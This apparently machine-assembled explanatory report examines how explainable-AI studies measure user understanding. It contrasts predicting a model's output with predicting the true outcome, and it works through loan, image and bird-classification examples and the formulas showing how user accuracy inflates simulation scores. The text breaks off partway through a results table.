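# Measuring whether users understand a model: predicting its output or predicting the true outcome

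## Two tests of understanding and what each is scored against

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It usually does this by showing users explanations of why a model gave an output, such as highlighted words, feature weights, similar past cases or a written reason. To find out whether an explanation has helped, researchers measure what the user understands, mostly with one of two tests. In a simulation test, the user predicts the model's output, and the researcher checks the prediction against the actual output. In an outcome test, the user gives their own answer to the question the model is meant to answer, with or without the model's help, and the researcher checks it against the truth.

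Published studies report both scores as evidence that people "understand" a system. The two scores can differ, as a single loan application shows.

### One applicant and two answers

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether each loan applicant "will repay" or "will default". For an applicant with a modest income and a clean credit record, it predicts "will repay". This prediction is the model output, whether or not it is right. Eighteen months later the borrower stops paying, so the true outcome (the correct answer for that input, also called the ground truth) was "will default". A model error is a difference between the model output and the true outcome. Such errors are common. For a user study in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) trained a default-risk model that correctly classified 83% of the loans held back for testing.

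A loan officer sees the same application with the model's output hidden. For the simulation test, the officer predicts the model's output for this applicant, and for the outcome test, whether the applicant will repay. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four cases.

| Case | Officer's prediction of the model | Officer's own answer | Simulation test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
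| Matches both | will repay | will default | success | success |
| Matches only the model | will repay | will repay | success | failure |
| Matches only the truth | will default | will default | failure | success |
| Matches neither | will default | will repay | failure | failure |

The tests disagree in the two middle rows. An officer who matches only the model may know it very well. For example, the officer may have learned that a clean credit record outweighs nearly everything else in the model's calculation, but then been misled about the borrower by that same record. This result should satisfy someone testing whether the officer understands the model, but not a bank that wants fewer bad loans. An officer who matches only the true outcome could be an experienced lender who judges borrowers well but has no idea how the model evaluates an application.

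The two tests have different correct answers here only because the model was wrong. If the borrower had repaid, the model's output and the true outcome would both have been "will repay", and an officer who gave that answer to both questions would have passed both tests, regardless of their reasoning.

In a third task, error prediction, the officer is asked whether the model is right or wrong about this applicant. Researchers normally ask this with the model's output on the screen, and the bottom row of the table shows a good reason to do so. The officer in that row expects the model to predict "will default" but personally believes the borrower will repay. Without seeing the output, this officer would conclude that the model is wrong and would be scored as correct, even though both beliefs are mistaken. With the output on the screen, the officer sees that the model predicts "will repay",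 agrees, and wrongly judges the model to be right.

### Where the tests came from

The simulation test grew out of simulatability, a property of models that was first described without any test. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, identified it as one of the things people meant when they called a model interpretable. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. Lipton explained this as being able to take the input data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. A points system with six questions meets this definition, but a network with a billion parameters does not.

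Lipton argued that if simulatability is the standard, no family of models is interpretable by nature, because a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model's size can also refer to the whole model or only the part used for one prediction. A decision tree with thousands of nodes may be too large to take in, even though a single prediction is easy to trace because each applicant passes through only a dozen of them. Lipton left "reasonable time" to judgement, reasoning that human capacities are limited enough that it could vary by only a few orders of magnitude. The essay also says that trust in a model may depend on which cases it gets right as well as how many, which is the idea behind error prediction, but it gives no procedure for measuring this.

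A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned to experiments. They complained that the field was running on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and asks whether the explanation improves the result. The outcome test belongs here in its purest form.
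- Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but gives them a simpler task, so that lay people can stand in for scarce and expensive experts.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores a formal property instead, for instance how few features a model uses.

Forward simulation appears at the second level. The participant gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The officer who predicts "will repay" passes because that matches the model's output, even though the borrower later defaults. Doshi-Velez and Kim scored the test this way because they wanted this level to measure only the quality of the explanation, and an explanation can be good even when the prediction it explains is wrong.

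Doshi-Velez and Kim added a second exercise, counterfactual simulation, in which participants see an input with its output and say what would have to change for the model to answer differently. Researchers now often reverse the exercise by editing the input themselves (the same applicant, but with one missed payment) and asking participants to predict the model's new output. Both versions score answers against the model's behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not assume that success on such exercises would automatically carry over to real work. They listed as an open problem which features of the real task a simplified one has to preserve.

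Current papers use "simulatability" in two senses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) stays close to Lipton's: a model is simulatable if a human can inspect all of it and calculate its output. The study caps the depth of its decision trees for that reason. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term for how far explanations help a person or a machine predict a model's outputs. The first sense describes a property that one can judge by inspecting the model, while the second is a difference in test scores, which can be large even for a model that nobody could calculate by hand.

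### Three targets behind 32 studies

Several years of such experiments produced many measures under different names. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that used explanations to improve people's understanding and measured the result quantitatively. They concluded that the measures address three targets, and they knew of no quantitative behavioral measure that falls outside them.

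Each loan application can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, placed by the applicant's income and debts. The task decision boundary is the line that separates applicants who will repay from those who will default. The model decision boundary is the line that separates applicants the model predicts will repay from those it predicts will default. In a decent model, the two lines are close but don't coincide. The model error is the strip between them, which contains the applicants the model gets wrong.

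In symbols, for an input X, the true outcome is f(X) and the model output is g(X). Model error is an indicator z(X), equal to 1 when f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 otherwise. None of this involves a user. The user comes in as a second set of functions, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, which stand for what the person believes about each of the first three. Understanding is then a matter of how closely a belief tracks its target:

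- a simulation test estimates how often gᴴ(X) = g(X);
- an outcome test estimates how often fᴴ(X) = f(X);
- error prediction estimates how often zᴴ(X) = z(X).

Several measures that look different share a target. Some experimenters ask which feature influenced the model most, or whether a higher income would raise or lower its prediction. Chen and colleagues treat these as coarse questions about the model decision boundary and group them with forward and counterfactual simulation. Studies of reliance, meaning how far a user's final answer follows the model output, fall under model error if they test whether people follow the model when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong.

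Which target matters depends on the user. In the paper's examples, loan officers mainly need to understand the task decision boundary, since their job is to lend to people who will repay. A rejected applicant may care more about the model's boundary, and most of all about model error, because an error is grounds for appeal. Developers look for errors so they can move the model's boundary, and auditors want to know whether the boundary and the errors comply with the law. An explanation could therefore help the applicant but not the officer, and a study with a single test would show only one of these results.

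When a task has only two possible answers and the user can see the model's output, as is common, knowing whether the model is wrong also tells the user the true outcome. If the officer sees "will repay" and judges it mistaken, the officer must predict "will default". Chen and colleagues treat error prediction and the outcome test as equivalent for such tasks. The equivalence fails with five risk grades, because the officer can be sure that grade B is wrong without knowing which grade is right.

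The scheme fits classification, where each input has one correct label. According to the paper, extending it to systems that generate text or images would take substantial further work. The scheme is also used to prove limits on what an explanation can improve on its own, but that proof needs assumptions beyond the scheme itself.

Some researchers don't count all three targets as tests of understanding. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. They classed forward simulation as understanding, but put people's accuracy when working with an AI under a separate heading, human-AI collaboration performance, because they take understanding to concern the user's mental model of how the system operates. On this view, the officer who matches only the truth has shown only skill at lending. The difference is partly one of labels,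 since Chen and colleagues would agree that this officer understands the task and not the model. It is also practical, because most of the evidence on one score comes from different participants, models and explanations than the evidence on the other. The survey's table lists 25 papers that tested understanding of the model objectively and about 20 that measured collaboration performance, and only five papers appear in both lists.

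### Asking people whether they understand

Asking users whether they understand the model takes less effort than either test. Rong and colleagues found this method in 22 of the papers they surveyed, typically as a questionnaire after the task with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Chen and colleagues left such ratings out of their classification. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) calls how well people think they have understood "subjective understanding" and contrasts it with their actual understanding. A misconception about the model is enough to make the two differ, because the person who holds it does not experience it as wrong.

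In a study by Chromik and colleagues, 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 online played private lenders and looked at 16 loan requests. Each request came with a predicted default risk and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to it. Participants felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested them on it. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth and first demonstrated it with devices such as bicycles and crossbows, which people believe they can explain until asked to.

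Users' ratings can also fail to distinguish informative explanations from empty ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. One group practised with informative explanations, another with empty ones that repeated what was already on the screen, and a third with none. On a later test without help, the informative group earned more bonus pay than both other groups. It also made smaller errors than the group with empty explanations, but its advantage in error over the group with no explanations was not statistically significant. Yet participants rated the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones. Hase and Bansal similarly found, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), that users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them anticipate the model's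 output in simulation tests on text and tabular data.

The most detailed comparison comes from Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 participants a series of curves, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly marked what an AI had used to sort the curve into class A or class B. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight partly off the stretch that mattered. Participants got 69% of the predictions right on average when the highlight was correct, but 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when only 55% of it was in the right place. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI works fell from 59% to 37%, so more than a third of the group that predicted at close to chance still reported understanding it. Across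 all conditions, no rating correlated with prediction accuracy at more than 0.24.

That experiment also casts some doubt on the measured score. Among the 23 people with correct highlights who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, only 12 could name the pattern that decided the class. Nine named a wrong one and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have learned a rule that they could not put into words, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge, so this is weak evidence that they were predicting without understanding. The simulated AI was always correct, so its output and the true outcome were identical for every curve, and a participant's answer matched either both or neither. The study compares felt with demonstrated ability very well, but this design means it has no bearing on the two middle rows of the loan table.

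In one study, however, people's ratings of their own understanding did predict how well they scored, as did their confidence in their answers. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, gave 252 people explanations of rejected loan applications that described what would have led to approval, such as a higher income, and then asked them twelve questions to test their understanding of the system. The method behind these explanations guarantees that the changes it describes would reverse the model's decision. Baer and colleagues likewise found their only consistent correlations, between 0.28 and 0.43, in the group whose highlights were fully correct. People may be able to judge their own understanding fairly well when the explanation is accurate, but no study has yet tested this directly, and users outside a laboratory seldom have a way to check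 whether an explanation is accurate.

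## How knowing the right answer can pass for knowing the model

A loan officer who has never studied the bank's model can still do well on a simulation test by judging each applicant and giving that judgement as the prediction of the model's output. If the officer and the model are both accurate about borrowers, they will agree most of the time. The formulas and worked cases below show how large this effect can be. They are original to this report unless credited to a named source.

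### The score of a user who ignores the model

Take a task with two possible answers and three quantities:

- a is the model's accuracy, the share of inputs on which its output matches the true outcome;
- h₁ is the user's own accuracy on the inputs the model gets right;
- h₀ is the user's own accuracy on the inputs the model gets wrong.

Where the model is right, its output is the true outcome, so a user who simply answers the question matches the output with probability h₁. Where the model is wrong, its output is the other answer. The user can then match it only by being wrong too, which has probability 1 − h₀. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

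simulation score = a·h₁ + (1 − a)(1 − h₀).

On an outcome test, the same answers would score a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₀. The first term is the same in both scores, so they differ only on the model's errors, by (1 − a)(1 − 2h₀). If the model is right 90% of the time, the scores differ by at most 10 points.

Suppose that a = 0.9 and that the user is also right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is. The simulation score is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The user has learned nothing about the model but predicts 82% of its outputs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who always knows the truth has h₁ = h₀ = 1 and scores exactly a. Someone who knew which borrowers would default would therefore predict 83% of the outputs of Chromik and colleagues' default-risk model without ever having seen it.

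The more accurate the model, the weaker a high score is as evidence that a user understands it. A user who always predicts the model's output scores 1, and a user who always predicts the true answer scores a, the model's accuracy. The gap of 1 − a is 40 percentage points for a model with 60% accuracy and one point for a model with 99%. Short tests make this worse, because only inputs the model gets wrong can distinguish the two users. If a researcher draws 20 inputs at random for a model that is right 90% of the time, the test will contain two model errors on average, and about one such test in eight will contain none. The same problem arises when a language model takes the participant's place, because it too can solve the task directly.

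A user can also raise their simulation score by getting the outcome wrong more often when the model is wrong. Keep a and h₁ at 0.9 but lower h₀ to 0.6. The outcome score falls from 0.90 to 0.87, while the simulation score rises from 0.82 to 0.85. A user who makes exactly the model's mistakes gets a perfect simulation score, even if they never think about the model. An officer who gives a clean credit record as much weight as the bank's model does would come close to this.

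### Balancing right and wrong outputs

One remedy is to pick the inputs so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Setting a = 0.5 in the formula turns the score into

0.5 + (h₁ − h₀)/2.

This equals the guessing level of 0.5 only if h₁ = h₀, meaning that the user does equally well on the inputs the model gets right and the inputs it gets wrong. With h₁ = 0.9 and h₀ = 0.6, the score is 0.65. The user still knows nothing about the model, and gains the extra 15 points only by making more mistakes on the inputs the model gets wrong. The bias can also lower the score. If the researcher collects the model's errors from inputs that people find unusually easy, h₀ may exceed h₁. With h₁ = 0.85 and h₀ = 0.95, the score is 0.45.

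Vision researchers have studied, for other reasons, whether people and models find the same items hard. To learn whether neural networks recognise objects the way people do, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, checked whether the two make errors on the same pictures. They began by working out how often two observers would agree if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, both are right or both are wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the trials. This is the simulation formula above with h₁ = h₀. The share can be very large, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives a value of 0.905 for two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time.

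To remove this expected agreement, Geirhos and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists apply to pairs of raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 0 when the two observers' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same trials. Its numerator is 2a(1 − a)(h₁ − h₀), so kappa is positive exactly when h₁ is larger than h₀. Published kappas therefore show the direction in which a balanced simulation test will be biased.

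The networks available in 2020 had only a slight tendency to make the same errors as people. Geirhos and colleagues found kappas close to zero between people and standard image classifiers on two kinds of altered pictures, line drawings and objects with another object's texture. The errors of more recent models overlap more with people's. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and 20 vision-language models to 960 two-option questions about images. The strongest models that read the image and question together tended to miss the same items as people with unlimited viewing time, more than accuracy alone would predict. The highest kappas were around 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the majority of the others when they read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. The 2020 and 2026 studies used quite different tasks, so the rise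 can't be attributed to better models alone.

A kappa of 0.4 can substantially raise a user's score on a balanced test. The user with h₁ = 0.9 and h₀ = 0.6, facing a model with 90% accuracy, has a kappa of about 0.26 with that model. If kappa rose to 0.4 while both overall accuracies stayed the same, the user's balanced simulation score would be about 0.73. A real individual's kappa may well be lower than 0.4, since Kang and colleagues compared each model with the majority answer of a small group, which is steadier than one person's answers.

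Reporting kappa in place of the raw simulation score removes the agreement that comes from accuracy but not the agreement that comes from shared difficulty, so a user who knows nothing about the model still gets a kappa of 0.26 in the example. Kappa also fails for very good models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when both observers are perfect, because the calculation divides by zero. No other correction would help in that case, because a test in which nobody made errors contains no information about shared errors.

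### More than two classes

With two classes, a user and a model who are both wrong must have given the same answer. With more classes they need not. Let m be the probability that, when both are wrong, the user has picked the model's particular wrong answer. The score of a user who just answers the question becomes

a·h₁ + (1 − a)(1 − h₀)·m.

If there are ten classes and the user's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong ones, m is 1/9. For a = h₁ = h₀ = 0.9, the score is 0.811, compared with 0.820 for two classes. Extra classes therefore hardly reduce the problem, and a user who knows the truth perfectly still scores a. Extra classes also lower the expected score for guessing from 50% to 10%, which makes the same score look more impressive.

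Balancing also works less well. On a ten-class test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, this user scores 0.46, which is below one half but more than four times the guessing level of 0.10. A researcher who compares the score with guessing will conclude that the user understands the model. Real mistakes are also not spread evenly across the wrong classes. Someone who misjudges a photograph of a Yorkshire terrier will usually call it another small terrier, and the model may do the same, which raises m.

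### When people predict the model by answering for themselves

There is good evidence that many participants in simulation tests start from their own answer instead of trying to work out the model, which makes this problem important in practice. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, named this habit belief projection, meaning that people assume the model will answer as they would. The idea comes from research on how people predict one another, where they often use their own beliefs as a first guess about somebody else's.

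The model in their experiment was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Participants were told that a robot had been trained to classify images and sometimes made mistakes. On each of 150 trials, they saw one photograph and two labels, and guessed which label the robot had chosen. When the robot had been wrong, the labels were the correct one and the robot's choice, such as "barn" and "flagpole" for a barn it had called a flagpole. When it had been right, the second label was a category it often confused with the correct one. Participants got no feedback. The robot had been right on 50 of the photographs and wrong on 100.

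This unusual mix makes it easy to recognise different kinds of user. Yang and colleagues described three ideal ones:

| Ideal user | Success where the model is right | Success where the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Simulates the model perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows the truth and projects it | 100% | 0% | 33% |

The last row is the formula with a = 1/3 and h₁ = h₀ = 1.

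A control group of 76 people saw only the photograph and the labels. Another 66 also received explanations in the form of example images and saliency maps. An algorithm chose four examples, two from each category, because they would lead a simulated learner to the robot's answer. A saliency map, which marks the regions that mattered most to the classification, accompanied the photograph and each example. The last row of the following table, which is not from the paper, applies each group's two success rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

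| Correct predictions of the model | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model was right (50 images) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Where the model was wrong (100 images) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All 150 images | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Calculated for a model that is right 90% of the time | 80.0% | 75.4% |

The control group was right on 85% of the model's correct outputs but on only a third of its errors, which puts it nearest to the belief projector. Its overall score of 49.8% is about what people would get by tossing coins, but they would be right half the time in both of the first two rows.

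The explanations raised the average score by about five points, which combines a gain of more than eleven points on the model's errors with a loss of more than six on its correct outputs. The overall effect therefore depends on the share of errors in the test. In the experiment, errors made up two thirds of the images, so the gain outweighed the loss. With the same success rates on each kind of output, the two groups would tie on a model that is right about 64% of the time. The explanations would lower the score for any more accurate model, by 4.6 points at 90% accuracy. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a different share of errors, which is plausible here because nobody told them, trial by trial, how often the robot had been wrong.

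Suspicion surely explains part of the trade, since strange-looking saliency maps put people off the obvious label, and that helps on a test with 100 errors. But people who doubted the robot at random should have lost at least as much on its correct outputs as they gained on its errors. The gain was nearly twice the loss, so the explanations must have given them some idea of where to doubt. On a balanced test, this would raise the score by about two and a half points, from 58.9% to 61.4%, which is much less than the eleven-point gain.

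Splitting the scores also showed that the two kinds of explanation help with different images. Across all 631 participants and 15 versions of the test, saliency maps improved predictions where the model was wrong and worsened them where it was right. With the maps, people chose the true label less often in both cases. Carefully chosen example images led to better predictions than randomly chosen ones where the model was right, but made no significant difference where it was wrong. A single average would have shown only a small gain in "understanding" from each kind of explanation.

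### Is it projection, or faith in the machine?

The control group's results fit belief projection, but they don't prove it. Yang and colleagues never asked participants what they thought the picture showed. They used the true label in place of participants' own answers, reasoning that people are good at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs. If the control participants simply gave their own answers, their h₁ was 0.85 and their h₀ about 0.67, which would mean they were worse at naming the pictures that the model got wrong. Alternatively, some participants may have recognised a few pictures as likely to fool a machine. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

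The study's best additional evidence for belief projection concerns familiarity. Seven raters judged whether they could match the images in each pair of categories to the right labels. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the model when it was right, and the worse they predicted it when it was wrong. Belief projection implies this pattern, since people who are sure of their own answer are more likely to assume the model will give the same one. Saliency maps weakened both effects.

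*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), by three of the same researchers, reports a preregistered follow-up, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. It used 89 images, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Without explanations, participants predicted that the model would choose the true label on 73% of trials, although it had done so on only a third of the images. Saliency maps raised participants' accuracy at predicting the model by about 14 percentage points on images it had classified wrongly and lowered it slightly on those it had classified correctly, the same pattern as in the earlier study. On 33 of the 89 images, the explanation made predictions worse.

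The follow-up also offers an account of how people move away from their first guess. It takes the form of Bayes' rule:

P(label | explanation, image) ∝ P(explanation | label, image) × P(label | image).

The last factor is what a person believes about the classifier's answer before seeing any explanation. The factor before it measures how well the highlighted region fits each label. To estimate it, the researchers had other participants draw around the parts of the picture they considered important for that label. If the robot's highlight covers the weathervane on a barn and ignores the walls, it looks more like what a person would circle for "flagpole" than for "barn", so the prediction shifts toward "flagpole". This model has one adjustable number, and its predictions correlated at 0.86 with how often participants correctly predicted the classifier on each image. It did better than a version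 that left out the explanation.

That is an impressive description of how explanations change predictions, but it is weaker evidence about where the starting belief comes from. The researchers took that belief from the control group's guesses about the model, not from people's own answers. The equation would work equally well if participants had started by assuming that computers are usually right. Someone who thinks "the robot is accurate, and this is a barn" gives the same answer as someone who thinks "the robot sees what I see". The difference doesn't matter for the formula at the start of the section, since both users give their own best answer, but it does matter for what would correct them. Learning the model's error rate might help the first user, but the second also needs to learn that the model relies on different things than they do.

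Tasks without a correct answer can separate the two explanations, because trusting the model to be accurate doesn't help people predict what it will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 Americans made nine economic choices, such as how many tokens to bet on a risky gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot (GPT-4o, released in 2024) would choose on average if it had to decide for a human user, with a bonus for coming within 10% of its actual average.

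He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with two numbers, ρ and r:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice).

Someone with correct beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1, and the formula then reduces to the AI's choice. A positive ρ means that people project their own preferences onto the AI, and an r below 1 means that they think it is more like the average human than it is. Participants made both errors. In every problem the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the chatbot's, and people who gave more themselves, for example, expected the chatbot to give more. Participants with more experience of AI projected no less and were no more accurate. In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants and projected onto them about as strongly as the first group had onto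 the chatbot.

So people project even where accuracy is not an issue, and not only with pictures. However, participants made their own choices before predicting the chatbot's, which may have put those choices in their minds. A simulation test that never asks for participants' own answers would avoid this effect, but researchers could not then detect projection directly. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer models' choices may be closer to the average human's. That would change how wrong people's predictions are, but not their tendency to start from their own choices, which He and colleagues found by comparing participants' predictions with one another.

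### One answer scored against both targets

Readers can see where a simulation score comes from if a study records whether each answer matches the truth and whether it matches the model, and separates the model's correct outputs from its errors. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026), a pilot study published in November 2026, allows this. It tested four kinds of explanation for classifiers that identify bird species from photographs. Grad-CAM is a heat map of influential regions. ProtoViT matches small patches of the photograph to patches of training images. PDiscoFormer divides the bird into parts and shows the evidence from each as a heat map. IsoPartFormer, the researchers' own method, assigns each part a percentage computed from that part alone.

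In the relevant task, 33 participants saw a photograph of a bird and four explanations, each supporting a different species. Tomczyk and colleagues hid the species names and asked which explanation belonged to the bird's true species, warning that the model could be wrong. Each method had 99 trials, and the model was correct in about half of them. They scored every answer twice, once against the true species and once against the species the model had chosen, and called the second score simulatability. The last column below is not in the paper, but follows from the published percentages and the number of trials.

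| Explanation | True species, all trials | True species, model right | True species, model wrong | Model's species, all trials | Model's species, model wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 32.0% | 38.4% | 28% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 24.5% | 46.5% | 39% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 33.3% | 37% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 46% |

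Guessing would give 25% in every column. The scores for Grad-CAM and ProtoViT differ by only one answer out of 99 on the true species but by eight percentage points on simulatability, so an outcome score alone would have made them look equivalent.

The participants in Tomczyk and colleagues' study were trying to name the bird, like the user in the formula, and weren't asked to predict the model's answer. Tomczyk and colleagues still take the simulatability column as a sign that their explanations make the model's decisions easier to anticipate. Of IsoPartFormer's 51 matches with the model, 28 came from trials on which the model was right, so any participant who named the true species on those trials automatically matched the model.

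The other 23 came from the 50 trials on which the model was wrong. Participants missed the true species on 35 of those trials, and on 23 of the 35 they chose the model's species. If their mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 12 would have matched the model's answer. In the notation for several classes, m was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for an even spread. People rarely share this many of a model's mistakes by chance, so the explanation probably drew them to the model's answer, perhaps because the evidence for that species looked strongest. The participants accepted that answer as the true one, so they were relying on the model rather than predicting its output, although one could still count this as the explanation conveying what the model favours.

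With 33 participants, the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The only significant difference in finding the true species was between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), and the paper reports no significance test for simulatability. In a separate task, participants judged from a single explanation whether the model's hidden prediction was correct. They did best with Grad-CAM, reaching a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on right and wrong predictions) of 64.6%, against 53.4% with IsoPartFormer. The PDiscoFormer results are another reason to report the two rates separately. Participants recognised 77.6% of its correct predictions but only 24.0% of its wrong ones, because they judged about three quarters of its predictions to be correct whether they were or not.

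## Designing a test of predicting the model

A score on a simulation test reflects both what participants learned from the explanations and what they already believed about borrowers, birds or films. Testing the same people before and after they see explanations is one way to separate the two. Hase and Bansal did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and several later designs copy theirs or try to fix problems with it.

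### The forward test and the counterfactual test

In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output for a new input. With the bank's model from the loan example, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The officer studies 16 past applications, each with its true outcome and the model's output, but without explanations.
2. The officer puts these away and predicts the model's output for 32 new applications.
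3. The officer studies the same 16 applications again, this time with an explanation of each output.
4. The officer predicts the model's output for the same 32 new applications a second time, again without explanations.

The result is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. If the officer gets 20 of the 32 right in step 2 and 24 in step 4, the change is 12.5 percentage points. In step 3 the officer might notice that a clean credit record repeatedly pushed the model strongly toward "will repay", while a low income hardly counted. In step 4 the officer would then predict "will repay" for a new applicant with a clean record and a low income, even if the officer doubts that the applicant will repay.

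In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input with its true outcome and the model's output, next to an edited version of the input. The participant then predicts the model's output for the edited version. There is no separate learning phase. In the second round, the participant sees the same items again with an explanation of the model's output for the original input.

In one of Hase and Bansal's test items, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An algorithm then changed the sentence to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the output stayed positive. Three of six answers were correct before the explanations, and five of six were correct afterwards. One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that pushed the model toward positive, and "sucks"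 as pushing less strongly toward negative. The edit kept the first two words and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning, so a reader could work out that little would change.

Another item shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its output switched to negative when the sentence was changed to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right. One explanation was that a positive output was very likely if the sentence contained "bittersweet". But the edit had removed that word, and a sufficient condition can't tell users what the model does when the condition is missing.

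Some researchers have kept Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, in which participants make the edit themselves. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people change one attribute of a wine or a mushroom to flip the model's output. Participants succeeded on 43.6% of the wine trials if they had learned from a table of weights, and on 26.8% if they had learned from a decision tree. The researchers conclude that this task is harder than forward simulation, where accuracies were between about 64% and 79%. They are probably right, because participants have to reason backwards from the output they want. But the raw scores exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because guessing gets half the answers right in a forward test with two classes, while a random edit would usually flip the output much less often. Researchers also use counterfactual tests to measure how well people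 and machines predict language models, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

### Four precautions and a gap

Hase and Bansal described their tests as the first to combine four precautions. They kept the explained inputs separate from those in the forward test, because an explanation of an output often contains that output. They also measured how well participants predicted the model before seeing any explanations. On one of the two datasets, their students were already right about 71% of the time, so researchers who tested them only afterwards could have attributed all of that accuracy to the explanations.

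The third precaution was to balance the test inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong. Edited reviews have no recorded true outcome, so for the counterfactual test the researchers instead used equal numbers of edits that changed the model's output and edits that did not.

Finally, participants had to answer every item. If they could skip items, accuracy could be high even when an explanation covered only a few obvious cases, because participants might answer only those.

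Scoring the change also removes much of the effect of the belief projection described in the previous section. Any gain participants get from answering for themselves is present in both rounds, so the subtraction cancels it. This works only if the explanations don't affect that habit, and the saliency maps in Yang and colleagues' experiments affected it. Hase and Bansal's main results average over the model's errors and its correct outputs, so a gain on one and a loss on the other could average to zero.

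The balancing also has a drawback. The students knew that the model would be wrong half the time, because the screening test checked that they understood this, so they had good reason to distrust the obvious answer. Users of the real models, which were right more than 80% of the time, would have much less reason to do so.

A more serious gap is the lack of a control group that studied the 16 examples twice without explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but in the forward test, people had also seen the same examples and outputs a second time by then, and could have learned something from that alone. A control group would separate the two effects, and some later studies have one.

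### What 39 tests found

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. After exclusions, 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained. Half of the conditions used the film reviews, and the other half used census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

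Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum of features and lists those with the largest weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the output is very likely to stay the same. The prototype method shows the stored example that is most similar to the input by the model's own measure. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that ends with a different output. The composite explanation combines all four.

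The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The two middle columns and the two on the right divide the same responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
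| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
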